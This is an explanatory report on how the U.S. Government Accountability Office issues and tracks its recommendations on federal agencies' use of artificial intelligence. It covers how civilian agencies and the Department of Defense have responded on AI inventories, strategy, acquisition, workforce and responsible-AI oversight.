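# GAO's recommendations on artificial intelligence and how agencies have responded

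## How GAO issues, tracks and closes recommendations

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the U.S. federal government for Congress. Congress created it in 1921, and it belongs to the legislative branch, outside the departments it examines. The Comptroller General heads the office. According to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal 2025, it had the equivalent of about 3,550 full-time staff that year, issued 671 reports and other products, and made 1,833 new recommendations. Each recommendation is a numbered action that GAO asks a named agency head to take.

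Since 2022, GAO has made dozens of recommendations on how agencies plan for artificial intelligence (AI), buy it, staff it, list their uses of it and control it. Its December 2023 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, contains 35 recommendations to 19 agencies.

Agencies do not have to follow GAO's recommendations. GAO (2014) wrote that "we don't have the authority to make agencies take our recommendations". However, under the U.S. Code, each agency must give GAO the information it requires about the agency's duties, activities and financial transactions, and GAO can go to court to enforce its access. It can therefore make a department hand over its records on AI systems.

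### From request to published report

GAO begins an audit when a law requires it, a congressional committee requests it, or the Comptroller General starts it on the office's own authority, according to *Agency Protocols* (GAO, 2019), the rules for GAO's dealings with the agencies it audits. Most of the work comes from Congress, which made 538 requests and new mandates in fiscal 2025. At the start of an audit, GAO notifies the agency of the subject and the questions, and expects a first meeting within 14 days of asking for one.

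The auditors compare what an agency does with what it should be doing, and a finding also has to explain why the two differ and what harm results. The standards come from outside the audit. For the December 2023 report, GAO drew them from a statute, executive orders and guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management. In many of its AI recommendations, GAO therefore asks an agency to do something that a law or presidential order already requires. The recommendation adds no legal force to that duty, but it documents the agency's failure to meet it.

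Before drafting its report, GAO meets with the agency again to check the facts. Staff may discuss possible recommendations at this meeting but do not provide them in writing. GAO then sends the agency the draft and generally allows 7 to 30 days for comment. It expects a single position from the whole agency, with reasons for any disagreement. The agency may concur (agree) with a recommendation, concur in part, or disagree.

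If an agency's comments on a draft lead GAO to make a significant change, the U.S. Code requires GAO to state the change and the reason for it in the final report. If GAO and the agency still disagree, GAO reports the disagreement, gives its own view and usually prints the agency's letter in an appendix. An agency cannot block a report by withholding comments, because GAO may issue it without them.

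Even when an agency concurs with a recommendation, GAO cannot make it follow through. The U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* does require the agency head, within 180 days of the report, to send GAO and several congressional committees a written statement of the action taken or planned on each recommendation. Congress' *Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act* (2019) extended that deadline from 60 days. It also requires each agency to list, in its annual budget justification to Congress, every public GAO recommendation that has been open, or closed without implementation, for at least a year. The agency must justify in detail any that it has decided not to implement, though the act sets no penalty for refusing to implement them.

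### What the database shows

GAO publishes the status of each recommendation online, except for those that an agency deems classified or sensitive. Each entry gives the agency, the text of the recommendation, its status, and a comment that usually includes the date of GAO's latest information. Some entries also have the label "Priority Rec." under the agency's name. The comment on a new recommendation is often a stock sentence. In a December 2026 copy of its *Information Management* page, for example, GAO wrote only that it would provide an update on six June 2026 recommendations about the National Guard Bureau "when we confirm what actions the agency has taken".

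GAO explained in 2009 that a recommendation stays open when the agency has not acted but still may, is planning to act, or has done only part of what GAO asked. The status "Open – Partially Addressed" indicates some progress, but an agency may also have made progress on a recommendation marked only "Open." For example, in an April 2026 copy of the entries for the December 2023 report, a recommendation to OMB is marked "Open" above a comment that OMB had met most of the requirement.

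"Closed – Implemented" means that GAO accepts the agency's action as meeting the recommendation or, in substance, its intent. The action can differ from the one GAO proposed. Before GAO closes the recommendation this way, its staff must verify and document the action, and a senior executive and a separate quality-assurance office must both review the decision.

GAO can also close a recommendation as no longer valid because circumstances have changed, even if the agency has done nothing. Some GAO pages, including *Recommendations*, use the label "Closed-not implemented", which GAO has applied more broadly. In 2009 GAO also used it where the Department of Defense (DOD) had indicated that it did not intend to act. The 2019 protocols mention only changed circumstances, and in the April 2026 copy an item that the White House science office had rejected was still open. AI recommendations seem especially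 exposed to closure because of changed circumstances, since so many rest on executive orders and memoranda that a later administration can withdraw.

A recommendation to the Department of Transportation shows how GAO ordinarily closes a recommendation that an agency has carried out. In November 2020, OMB issued M-21-06, a memorandum on how agencies should approach the regulation of AI in the private sector. In December 2023, GAO recommended that the department review its legal authorities over AI and send OMB a plan for following the memorandum (Recommendation 24). The department concurred, sent OMB its plan in April 2024 and gave GAO the evidence in May. Some months after making the recommendation, GAO confirmed from the documents that the department had reviewed its authorities and submitted a plan, and closed the recommendation as implemented. The recommendation did not cover whether the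 department went on to regulate AI differently.

Recommendation 25 to the same department concerned its AI use case inventory, the yearly list of current and planned AI uses that federal rules require. The department also gave GAO its latest inventory in May 2024, but had prepared it under the previous year's instructions, and GAO left the recommendation open.

The main weakness of these entries is that they are often out of date. GAO policy requires staff to update each status at least once a year, by September 30, but in the April 2026 copy many open items still had comments from the spring and summer of 2024. For instance, the Department of Agriculture told GAO in March 2024 that it would finish its two tasks by December 1 of that year. In the April 2026 copy, both were still marked "Open", with no information on whether the department had met that deadline. Other entries are more current.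 In the December 2026 copy, comments on three AI recommendations to the military services date from July 2026.

When a recommendation is marked "Open" and its latest comment is old, the agency may have done nothing, it may have acted without sending proof, or GAO may not yet have assessed or posted what it received. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency told GAO in June 2024 that it had updated its AI inventory but did not supply the inventory, so the recommendation stayed open. "Open" is most safely read to mean that GAO had not accepted the work as done as of the comment's date.

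GAO removes closed recommendations from its database of open recommendations, so anyone counting results there will find only the unfinished ones. The web page for each report lists both open and closed recommendations.

### The implementation rate

GAO sums up agencies' responses in a single percentage, the implementation rate. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal 2025 defines it as the share of all recommendations in products issued five fiscal years earlier that agencies had implemented by the end of the current fiscal year. The federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30, so the fiscal 2025 rate is the share of recommendations made between October 2019 and September 2020 that agencies had implemented by September 30, 2025. GAO calls the measure conservative because partially implemented recommendations don't count as implemented.

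The government-wide result, which GAO published in January 2026, was 77 percent, against a target of 80 percent. OMB's rate was 50 percent, and it had 176 open recommendations in June 2026. That is a poor record for the office that writes much of the guidance other agencies follow on AI, though the rate covers every subject on which GAO audits OMB and is not specific to AI.

The rate rose from 70 percent in fiscal 2024 to 77 percent in fiscal 2025 after GAO began counting recommendations implemented within five years instead of four. Both figures cover recommendations made in fiscal 2020, so the increase shows that agencies implemented more of the same recommendations with an extra year, rather than a recovery. Some increase was expected, because in GAO's historical data the rate rose from 70 percent after four years to 74 percent after five. The 77 percent is therefore somewhat better than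 usual.

FedScoop, a news site covering federal technology, reported in May 2026 that agencies and Congress had implemented about 77 percent of GAO's recommendations on duplication and cost savings. That figure matches the five-year rate but is a separate measure, covering only this body of work from 2011 to 2026.

GAO's five-year rate does not yet cover any AI recommendation made since 2022. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal 2026, published on November 16, 2026, moves the five-year window only as far as recommendations made in fiscal 2021. Those made in fiscal 2022 will enter the rate on September 30, 2027, and those made in fiscal 2023 a year later. The report of December 12, 2023 falls in fiscal 2024, which began on October 1, 2023, so its 35 recommendations will enter the rate on September 30, 2029. Agencies will then have had almost five years and ten months to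 act on them, but as of December 2026 they have had only three years. The share closed so far is therefore not comparable with the 77 percent, and GAO's performance report gives no government-wide rate after two or three years that could be used instead.

Agencies can also reach a high implementation rate after five years while acting slowly. In the Mercatus Center's *Implementing Solutions*, a former GAO attorney and managing director testified to Congress that agencies often fail to act on audit recommendations promptly and that the data on implementation lack transparency. Delay is probably more harmful with AI than with most subjects, since the systems in use can change completely within five years.

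### Pressure without compulsion

GAO's main tool for getting agencies to act faster is the priority letter. Since 2015 it has written to the heads of selected agencies about the open recommendations it thinks most deserve their attention, because acting on them could save large sums, curb fraud and mismanagement, or improve major decisions. It sent 31 of these letters in fiscal 2025. That year it also wrote for the first time to chief financial officers and chief information officers at selected agencies. A chief information officer runs an agency's information technology, so a letter to that officer may well reach someone closer to the AI systems than the agency's head.

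Letters have no legal force either. Congress has stronger tools. It can hold hearings on an agency's progress, withhold funds, or write a recommendation into law, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), the priority letter to OMB of August 4, 2026. How often Congress will use these tools is uncertain. GAO's senior executives testified 46 times in fiscal 2025, about half the target of 90, and GAO attributed the shortfall partly to committees holding fewer hearings.

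GAO can also ask Congress to act, through what it calls a matter for congressional consideration. In October 2026, it used one to suggest that Congress direct DOD to act on AI. Like recommendations to agencies, these requests are not binding. GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2026) counted 277 open matters on April 9, 2026, the oldest dating from 2001. Congress had fully addressed 11 in roughly the previous year. Over the longer run, though, nearly 80 percent of the more than 1,150 matters raised since 2000 have closed.

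GAO's August letter to OMB gives some idea of how high a priority AI is. GAO had named 37 priority recommendations for OMB in August 2024. Over the next two years, OMB implemented 11, and GAO closed eight as no longer valid, took the priority label off five and added seven, leaving 20. OMB had implemented fewer than half of the 24 that left the list. The acting Comptroller General, Orice Williams Brown, asked OMB's director to attend to three areas, none of which is AI: fraud against the government, improper payments, and a complete inventory of federal programs.

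An AI recommendation could still be among the 20, which GAO's letter did not list individually. The available evidence suggests otherwise. The December 2023 report made two recommendations to OMB, and neither carried the "Priority Rec." label in the April 2026 copy, by which time GAO had closed one of them. But GAO could have added the label to the open one between April and August, or given it to an AI recommendation from another report.

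## The 35 recommendations of 2023 to OMB and civilian agencies

GAO's two AI recommendations to OMB come from its December 2023 audit, which took 20 months. The audit, which GAO began on the Comptroller General's own authority, covered 23 civilian departments and agencies and the White House offices that set AI policy for the rest of the government. GAO left out DOD because it had recently published separate reports on AI there.

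### Incomplete lists of AI uses

GAO checked whether the agencies had met 18 requirements set out in four documents from 2019 and 2020. Two are executive orders from President Trump's first term, EO 13859 on American leadership in AI and EO 13960 on trustworthy AI in government. The others are OMB memorandum M-21-06 and the AI in Government Act of 2020. Auditors rated each requirement as fully, partially or not implemented, based on the evidence the agency supplied. Ten of the 23 agencies had met every requirement specific to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt.

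Twenty-eight of the 35 recommendations are based on EO 13960, which requires agencies to prepare and publish a yearly inventory of their AI use cases. The order also requires them to check whether the AI they already use complies with it, and to fix or retire any application that does not.

Twenty of the 23 agencies reported 1,241 current and planned uses of AI for fiscal 2022, from 390 at NASA to one at the Department of Education. The other three reported none. Agencies were already using AI in 228 of these cases. GAO wrote that most of the reported uses were still in planning, but in its own data only 516 were, about 42 percent of the total. The stage of another 346 was unknown.

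GAO judged only five of the 20 inventories comprehensive. The five appear to be from the agencies it did not ask for corrections: the Departments of Education and Justice, the National Science Foundation, the Social Security Administration and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce. Together they had listed 19 uses, less than 2 percent of the total, so the agencies with most of the reported uses had all submitted flawed inventories. Some had left out required details, such as whether a use was planned or in operation, and two had included uses that they later decided were not AI.

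Ten of the 19 agencies that received recommendations agreed with them, and three agreed in part. The Departments of Labor, State and the Treasury and the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) took no position. OMB accepted one recommendation and rejected the other. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) rejected the only one it received.

### Four closures

The 35 recommendations fall into four groups by the action GAO recommended. The counts below come from GAO's page for the report as it stood in April 2026.

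| What GAO asked for | Recommendations | Closed – Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Government-wide duties of OMB, OSTP and OPM | 6 | 3 |
| Plans to fix or retire AI that does not comply with EO 13960 | 10 | 0 |
| Reviews of regulatory authority and plans under M-21-06 | 4 | 1 |
| Corrections to AI use case inventories | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 35 | 4 |

GAO gave the same total in its September 2025 review of federal AI requirements. As of July 2025, OMB, OPM and the Department of Transportation had implemented four recommendations, and the other 16 agencies had implemented none. The match suggests that the page's total was still current then, even though many of its comments are old. GAO had assessed three of the four closed items in July 2024 and received the evidence for the fourth, Transportation's plan under M-21-06, that May, so progress seems to have stopped after mid-2024.

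The ten recommendations for plans to fix or retire AI probably matter most for how agencies use the technology, since the others concern lists, guidance, staffing and the regulation of private companies. GAO asked only for a plan, so an agency could close one of these recommendations before changing or retiring any system. No agency had closed one.

Three documents led to the four closures. A February 2024 OPM memorandum led to two closures. It listed federal rotational programs, which place employees temporarily in other jobs, and recommended ways to use them to bring in more staff with AI expertise. Transportation's plan led to the third closure. An executive order led to the fourth, closing a recommendation that OMB had rejected.

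That recommendation asked OMB to post a public roadmap, required by EO 13960, of the AI guidance it intended to write, with a schedule for consulting the public and finishing each piece. After GAO sent OMB a draft report with the recommendation, President Biden issued EO 14110 on October 30, 2023. This broad order on the safe development and use of AI set more than 100 requirements for agencies and listed actions for OMB, with deadlines. OMB told GAO that the new order had superseded the recommendation.

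GAO kept the recommendation but revised its report to say that EO 14110 would implement it. In July 2024, GAO decided that the order fully addressed the recommendation and closed it as implemented. Nothing in GAO's account suggests that the audit influenced the order, so this closure is weak evidence that OMB responded to GAO.

President Trump rescinded EO 14110 in January 2025, which ended the schedule that had satisfied GAO. The April 2026 copy still listed the recommendation as "Closed – Implemented".

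### Why 31 stayed open

OMB nearly met its other recommendation, which was to issue the guidance that the AI in Government Act required on how agencies acquire and use AI. OMB agreed. Its deputy director for management, Jason Miller, told GAO that a draft memorandum would meet the recommendation once final, according to Federal News Network. OMB issued the memorandum, M-24-10, in March 2024. By May, GAO had found that OMB had met most of the requirement, but OMB had not supplied the template that the act requires for agencies' compliance plans.

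OMB has since replaced M-24-10, and GAO's comment predates the new version, so it doesn't cover whether a template came with it. GAO's 2025 review still listed templates among OMB's duties. Officials from OMB and OSTP declined to meet with GAO for that review, although OSTP sent written feedback. OMB's refusal matters beyond its own recommendation because 15 of the others ask agencies to follow inventory instructions that OMB is responsible for.

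OPM had also carried out only part of one of the recommendations made to it. As of May 2024, it had estimated how many AI-related positions agencies had and forecast future numbers, as the law requires, but it had not created or updated an occupational series, the job category that would cover those positions.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) each responded to their inventory recommendations by sending GAO their 2023 inventories. GAO reviewed both in 2024 and found that they still had gaps. VA had performed all four duties GAO checked, which were preparing an inventory, publishing it, planning for updates and appointing a responsible official. But its inventory lacked some required information and contained errors.

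VA also has more AI uses to inventory than before. It reported 40 in 2023 and 229 in 2024, according to *Veterans Affairs* (Harris, 2025), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee. As of September 2025, VA had still not implemented the recommendation. The inventory instructions also change from year to year, so an agency that corrects last year's inventory may still not meet this year's requirements. GAO turned down one from Transportation that was based on old instructions.

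The Environmental Protection Agency told GAO in June 2024 that it had put a governance plan into effect in the last quarter of 2023 to comply with EO 13960. It supplied no documents, so GAO left the related recommendation open, along with the one on the agency's inventory. If the plan exists, sending GAO a copy could be most of the remaining work.

The recommendation to OSTP stayed open because OSTP and GAO disagreed. M-21-06 applies to agencies with authority to regulate AI, and GAO wanted OSTP to give agencies a list of those it covered. Burgan reported in MeriTalk, a technology news site, that OSTP objected because GAO's draft left out EO 14110 and OMB's draft memorandum. GAO replied that the memorandum was only a proposal. As reported, OSTP's objection doesn't address whether agencies needed the list. Transportation submitted its plan without one, so the list wasn't strictly necessary,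 though its absence may have left other agencies unsure of their duties.

In August 2024, GAO counted its recommendation to OSTP as a priority. It removed that status in June 2025 after reassessing the recommendation, but maintained that OSTP should implement it. In its June 2026 letter, GAO credited OSTP with implementing three other priority recommendations in the previous year and did not list AI among the areas needing attention. Because OSTP has acted on other GAO recommendations, its inaction on this one appears to be deliberate.

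As of July 2024, GAO had received no update on five of the open recommendations. Two were for the Department of Health and Human Services, and OSTP, OPM and the Department of Labor had one each. Agencies must send GAO and Congress a written statement within 180 days of a report, in this case by June 9, so these four seem to have missed the deadline.

Eight agencies gave GAO target dates for 15 recommendations, which were most of the other open ones. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing and property, expected to finish its plan by September 30, 2024. The Department of Energy aimed to correct its inventory by the end of 2024, and the Department of the Interior set three dates between December 1, 2024, and January 15, 2025. All 15 dates had passed when GAO counted again in July 2025, and it listed none of the eight agencies as having implemented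 a recommendation.

DHS is the clearest of these cases because a later document confirms the status. The department had expected to finish its M-21-06 plan by December 31, 2024, and its revised AI policies by January 31, 2025. *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2025), a GAO letter to DHS dated July 28, still listed all three of the department's AI recommendations as open, among 43 that GAO wanted the chief information officer to address. The letter's opening summary covered cybersecurity, a biometric database and financial systems, and the AI recommendations appeared only in the enclosure.

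### Changing rules

All 35 recommendations kept their basis when EO 14110 ended, because GAO had drawn them from the four older documents. In July 2025, GAO still included all four among the laws, orders and guidance that set AI requirements for agencies. The inventory duty now has a stronger legal basis, because the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022 wrote inventory requirements into law. As of the April 2026 copy, GAO had not closed any of the 35 as no longer valid.

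The changes probably did more harm to agencies' plans for complying. In 2024, several agencies intended to meet the older rules through work they were doing under the Biden administration's new ones:

- The Department of Education was writing guidance to cover both EO 13960 and EO 14110. It had accepted its recommendation only on the understanding that the newer order amended the older one.
- The Treasury pointed to an implementation plan that it would publish 180 days after M-24-10.
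- The State Department intended to update its inventory under OMB's 2024 instructions, which implemented EO 14110.

By April 2025 the president had rescinded the order, and OMB had replaced both of its 2024 memoranda. M-25-21, on the use and governance of AI, replaced M-24-10, and M-25-22 replaced a September 2024 memorandum on buying AI. Agencies could perhaps reuse much of what they had written, but GAO's latest comment on the open items dates from August 2024, too early to show whether they could.

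Agencies also have more AI requirements to meet than when GAO began the audit. In its 2025 review, GAO counted 94 current AI requirements with government-wide scope or effect, from five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda. These included publishing an AI strategy by September 30, 2025, and adopting a policy on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Agencies that had still not fixed their inventories under the 2020 order had to meet these requirements too.

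USAID reported 37 uses of AI, and GAO recommended that it correct its inventory. In May 2024 the agency told GAO it expected to finish by January 31, 2025, or one month after submitting its 2024 inventory to OMB. In early 2025 the Trump administration began dismantling USAID, and the State Department took over its remaining programs that July. The April 2026 copy still shows the recommendation as "Open" and addressed to USAID's administrator, with no mention of these events.

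This recommendation clearly seems to qualify for closure as no longer valid. GAO may not have revisited the entry, or it may have been waiting to find out what happened to USAID's systems. Any systems that the State Department kept should now appear in its own inventory, which a separate open recommendation covers.

### The September 2024 audit

Agencies did far better in GAO's next check on civilian AI requirements. In September 2024, GAO reported that the responsible agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the EO 14110 requirements it reviewed on AI management and hiring as of June 2024. According to Government Executive (2024), the requirements were due by the end of March 2024 and included issuing guidance on AI management, expanding the government's AI workforce and coordinating AI policy. GAO based its ratings on agency documents and interviews, much as it had in 2023.

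Short deadlines may have helped, but they can't be the whole explanation, because OMB had missed an earlier one. The AI in Government Act gave it 180 days from December 27, 2020, or until late June 2021, to publish draft guidance for comment. OMB published the draft on November 1, 2023, more than two years late and two days after President Biden issued EO 14110. It acted quickly once the sitting president wanted the work done, which isn't surprising, since OMB and OSTP belong to the president's own executive office. The Biden administration had inherited the duties of 2019 and 2020, however, from its predecessor.

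The 13 requirements GAO tested, out of more than 100 in EO 14110, were also easier to complete, and they fell to a handful of central offices. One office can write a memorandum or set up a coordinating body, while correcting an inventory means collecting accurate details on every AI project across a large department, then doing so again the next year. The 2023 recommendations show a similar split. Agencies closed three of the six on government-wide duties, but only one of the other 29.

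A smaller part of the gap may come from how GAO gathers evidence. During an audit, its staff collect documents and interview officials, so they are likely to find whatever an agency has done. When deciding whether to close an old recommendation, GAO relies more on the agency to send proof, so some finished work may go uncounted.

The perfect score also had only a brief effect, because President Trump rescinded EO 14110 about four months after GAO published the audit. EO 13960, for which agencies still had unfinished inventories and plans, remained in force.

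## Recommendations to the Department of Defense

GAO audited DOD separately from the civilian agencies. In three reports between March 2022 and December 2023, it made 14 recommendations on how the department plans, lists, buys and staffs its AI work. DOD agreed with 11 and partly agreed with the other three. By the end of August 2026, GAO had closed six of the 14 as implemented, compared with four of 35 in the civilian audit. But all six came from the first report, and GAO was flexible about what it accepted as implementation.

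### Strategy, inventory and collaboration

In the March 2022 report, GAO compared nine of DOD's AI strategies and plans with ten characteristics of a comprehensive strategy. All nine set out goals, but none fully described the resources DOD would need, the risks, or the outside factors that could interfere. GAO blamed these gaps on DOD, which had told the military services to write annexes to its 2018 AI strategy with little guidance on what to include.

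DOD also lacked a full list of its AI work. In April 2021 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which then led that work, gave Congress an inventory of 685 budget accounts that included AI activities. The inventory left out classified work and activities related to operations and maintenance, and it had no figure for total AI spending. AI work is hard to track partly because AI is usually one component of a larger system and has no budget line of its own.

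GAO then surveyed 39 organizations about how they worked together on AI. Respondents from 20 of them said unclear roles and responsibilities made collaboration harder. They also used different definitions of AI. Half used the one in a 2020 law, and only 24 percent used DOD's own.

DOD agreed with all seven recommendations. For four of them, it said it would start planning only after the office of its new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) was fully operational, which it expected by June 1, 2022. That office, also called the CDAO, replaced the center. The table shows what GAO had accepted by August 31, 2026.

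| No. | What GAO asked for | What GAO accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guidance telling DOD organizations to include every characteristic of a comprehensive strategy in future AI strategies | A new DOD strategy, issued in November 2023, that included the principles of GAO's AI accountability framework |
| 2 | Procedures and timelines for reviewing the AI strategy | March 2024 guidance with a process for annual reviews |
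| 3 | A roadmap for preparing the AI inventory and budget data | A roadmap that DOD supplied after a request from OMB |
| 4 | Guidance that defines outcomes and includes performance indicators | Outcomes in the 2023 strategy, and a process for developing indicators |
| 5 | A roadmap for the Joint Common Foundation, a shared AI platform | A roadmap for AI development tools, and replacements for the platform |
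| 6 | A timeline and guidance for common AI terminology | A September 2023 memo on terminology |
| 7 | Guidance on who is responsible for what in joint AI work | Nothing yet; the recommendation is open |

### What counted as implementation

Recommendation 5 is probably the loosest match. The Joint Common Foundation was a cloud platform where DOD organizations could share data and algorithms to build and test AI. The center began developing it in 2019, and 12 of the 39 organizations in GAO's survey named it among their most important joint activities with the center. DOD planned to finish a roadmap for the platform by August 2021 but still had no roadmap that November.

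In January 2023, officials told GAO that they had merged key parts of the platform into Advana, DOD's main data analysis system, and supplied a roadmap for AI development tools. The CDAO confirmed in September 2025 that DOD had stopped supporting the platform and that users had adopted alternatives. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented, though it could arguably have closed it as no longer valid because there was no longer a platform to plan for.

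DOD produced the kind of roadmap GAO wanted in Recommendation 3, but apparently in response to a request from OMB. Officials had told GAO that they would have a roadmap by the end of 2022, but GAO credits DOD with one only after OMB, following up on EO 14110 of October 2023, asked for a plan to capture AI investments. GAO decided that DOD's response to OMB also met the intent of the recommendation. EO 14110 had also led GAO to close the recommendation that OMB rejected.

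The inventory is still incomplete. In February 2026, CDAO officials counted 378 AI use cases, which isn't comparable with the 685 budget accounts of 2021. They also said the actual number of use cases was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. The incomplete inventory doesn't undo the closure of the recommendation, because GAO had asked only for a plan.

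In two other cases, GAO accepted less than the wording of the recommendation seems to require. For Recommendation 4, it had asked for guidance that includes performance indicators, but in its closing comment it described only a process for developing and assessing them. For Recommendation 1, it accepted the 2023 strategy because the principles of the strategy's framework "overlap with" the characteristics GAO had looked for. GAO didn't mention resources, risk or outside factors in that comment, the three characteristics that none of the nine earlier plans had fully covered.

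GAO has good reason to accept such actions, because an agency may find a better way to fix a problem than the one the auditors had in mind. Technology and organizations also change in the years it takes a department to respond. If GAO had required DOD to follow Recommendation 5 exactly, staff would have had to write a plan for a platform that DOD had abandoned. GAO doesn't accept everything, as shown by its workforce recommendations to DOD, which are all still unfinished.

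One objection to the term "implemented" is that it suggests GAO caused the change. GAO's implementation rate counts all six closures as successes, whether DOD acted because GAO asked or because OMB did.

The evidence of GAO's influence is strongest for Recommendation 6, since GAO wrote that the CDAO issued the terminology memo in response to it. The review process under Recommendation 2 also closely matches what GAO recommended. Recommendations 1 and 4 are harder to judge. The center was already updating the 2018 strategy when GAO published its report, so DOD would probably have issued a new one anyway, but DOD had also promised to draw on GAO's framework, and it did. There is little sign that GAO made a difference on Recommendations 3 and 5. On this reading, GAO's audit clearly contributed to two of the six closures and plausibly to two more. Checking whether an agency has met a recommendation's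 intent is a sensible way to decide whether it still has work to do, but a poor way to measure GAO's influence.

### The unfinished guidance on roles

Recommendation 7, on roles and responsibilities, has outlasted a series of promises:

- In October 2021, before GAO published its report, DOD officials expected to finish drafting an AI directive within 90 days.
- In September 2024, they expected the CDAO to publish a charter by October. A second document, the Capstone Directive, would then define the roles of DOD's components in joint AI work.
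- The CDAO issued the charter in November 2024.
- In August 2025, the Capstone Directive was still unpublished. DOD reorganized the CDAO that month and ordered an update of the directive that serves as its charter.
- In August 2026, the recommendation was still open. The new target is April 2027.

If DOD meets that target, it will have taken about five years to carry out a recommendation it accepted immediately. Reorganization explains some of the delay. The CDAO replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022 and reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense. In August 2025, DOD placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering, according to GAO's October 2026 report. Each change gave officials a reason to wait before defining everyone else's role, but also made the guidance more necessary because components had to work out again who was in charge.

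The delay had practical effects. By early 2025, DOD's inspector general had reported that stakeholders lacked a clear definition of the CDAO's roles, and that the lack of policy had caused confusion between the CDAO and the office of DOD's chief information officer. It also found that the CDAO was overdue in developing an implementation plan for the 2023 AI strategy. GAO had closed two recommendations partly on the basis of the March 2024 implementation guidance for that strategy. The findings don't strictly conflict, since guidance for components isn't the same as a plan, but they suggest that much of the work can remain undone after a recommendation is closed.

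### Acquisition guidance

For a June 2023 audit of how DOD buys AI, GAO asked 13 private companies how they acquire it and compared their answers with DOD's documents. Some companies, for example, stressed the need to consider intellectual property and data rights when negotiating a contract. Parts of DOD had informal resources that covered such points, but the department had no department-wide guidance and no timeline for writing any. Work on the guidance had paused when the CDAO's office was created, until the office had a clearer plan, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD lacks comprehensive guidance for acquiring AI technologies, says GAO* (2023).

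GAO asked the CDAO to make department-wide guidance a priority, and asked the Army, Navy and Air Force to write their own only after DOD had issued it. DOD and the services agreed. The order made sense because a service that wrote its guidance first might have had to rewrite it, but it also meant that a delay in DOD's guidance could delay the guidance of all three services.

In February 2025, the Navy told GAO that it expected to update its guidance within 90 days of the CDAO's AI strategy. Several Navy commands had started drafting policy while they waited. The Air Force also planned to finish after the CDAO's strategy, by January 2026. By July 2026, all three services had given GAO a target of January 2027, more than three and a half years after the audit. The Army's target is for an updated AI and autonomy roadmap, which may not contain all the oversight processes and goals that GAO wants.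 All three recommendations were still open in GAO's list of December 4, 2026.

The status of the department-wide recommendation is less clear. In an August 19, 2026 copy of the report's page, GAO still marked it "Open – Partially Addressed", with a comment from May 2025. GAO gave DOD some credit for its 2023 strategy, which includes guidance on adopting AI, and for a December 2024 implementation plan. The CDAO had also drafted a framework to help officials make decisions, which was under internal review. DOD also planned guidelines for generative AI and a contract through which the whole department could buy AI tools.

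By December 4, the recommendation had disappeared from GAO's list of open items. GAO removes recommendations once they are closed, so it probably closed this one between those dates. Its updated comments on the three services are consistent with this, since their targets no longer depend on the CDAO's strategy. But the list includes no date or reason. DOD may have issued the guidance, or GAO may have accepted another document in its place, as it did with several of the 2022 recommendations. GAO could also have closed the recommendation as no longer valid.

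GAO has since made a related request, that DOD systematically collect lessons from its AI purchases, and GAO reported that DOD agreed.

### The AI workforce

DOD usually tracks a specialized workforce by defining who belongs to it and then coding the relevant positions in its personnel systems. In December 2023, GAO found that DOD had defined AI work roles but had not decided who would do the remaining work, including the coding, or by when. DOD therefore could not say how many AI staff it had or forecast how many it would need. GAO recommended that the CDAO assign responsibility for the remaining steps and set a timeline for them. It also asked DOD to make its personnel plan consistent with its other plans on AI.

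DOD partly agreed with all three recommendations. It argued that GAO had confused the process for work roles, which describe tasks, with the one for occupational series, which are formal job categories. It also wanted GAO to name the under secretary for personnel as a coordinating office. DefenseScoop's *GAO urges Pentagon to better define and identify its AI workforce* reports that GAO rejected both points. GAO replied that DOD had not explained the alleged confusion and that the CDAO could already coordinate with the under secretary. MeriTalk's *GAO Pentagon failing to properly identify AI workforce* reports that GAO did remove examples of specific actions from the recommendations to give DOD more flexibility.

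In August 2024, DOD sent GAO a corrective action plan. DOD now fully accepted the recommendation on responsibility and expected to finish its response by the end of March 2027. It planned to code the AI work roles by September 2026 but said it needed more money to carry out the timeline recommendation in full. As of September 2025, the date of GAO's latest comments, DOD had provided nothing further, the first two recommendations were open, and the third was partially addressed. The target for coding has since passed, but GAO's comments predate it and don't show whether DOD met it.

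DOD's personnel plan for fiscal 2024 and 2025 included pilot programs for hiring AI talent, which GAO counted as progress on the third recommendation. But the plan still used "innovation workforce" and "digital talent" for groups that include AI staff, and GAO found the terms in DOD's various plans inconsistent, although the CDAO had issued its terminology memo in September 2023. GAO could close its 2022 recommendation on common terminology while the inconsistency that prompted it continued, because GAO had asked only for a timeline and guidance.

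### The responsible AI audit of October 2026

GAO returned to DOD's coordination and staffing problems in an October 14, 2026, report on Responsible AI, DOD's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. DOD adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and in 2022 set out 64 lines of effort for applying them. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 were incomplete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

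Between June and August 2025, GAO surveyed ten DOD components, including the military services, two intelligence agencies and Cyber Command, and asked each about one use of AI. The examples included automatic target recognition. EconoTimes reported these results:

- Nine components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to.
- Six respondents said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not.
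- Four said that no requirements for their system matched DOD's Responsible AI tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. The other seven said this would happen.

The ten cases show that some projects were going ahead without safeguards that DOD itself considers basic. Ten out of at least 378 can't show how common these gaps are, and GAO cautioned against generalizing from them. Some of the obstacles were practical. A Marine Corps respondent said the department's Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent said vendors didn't reveal enough about their models, Bot Mutiny reported.

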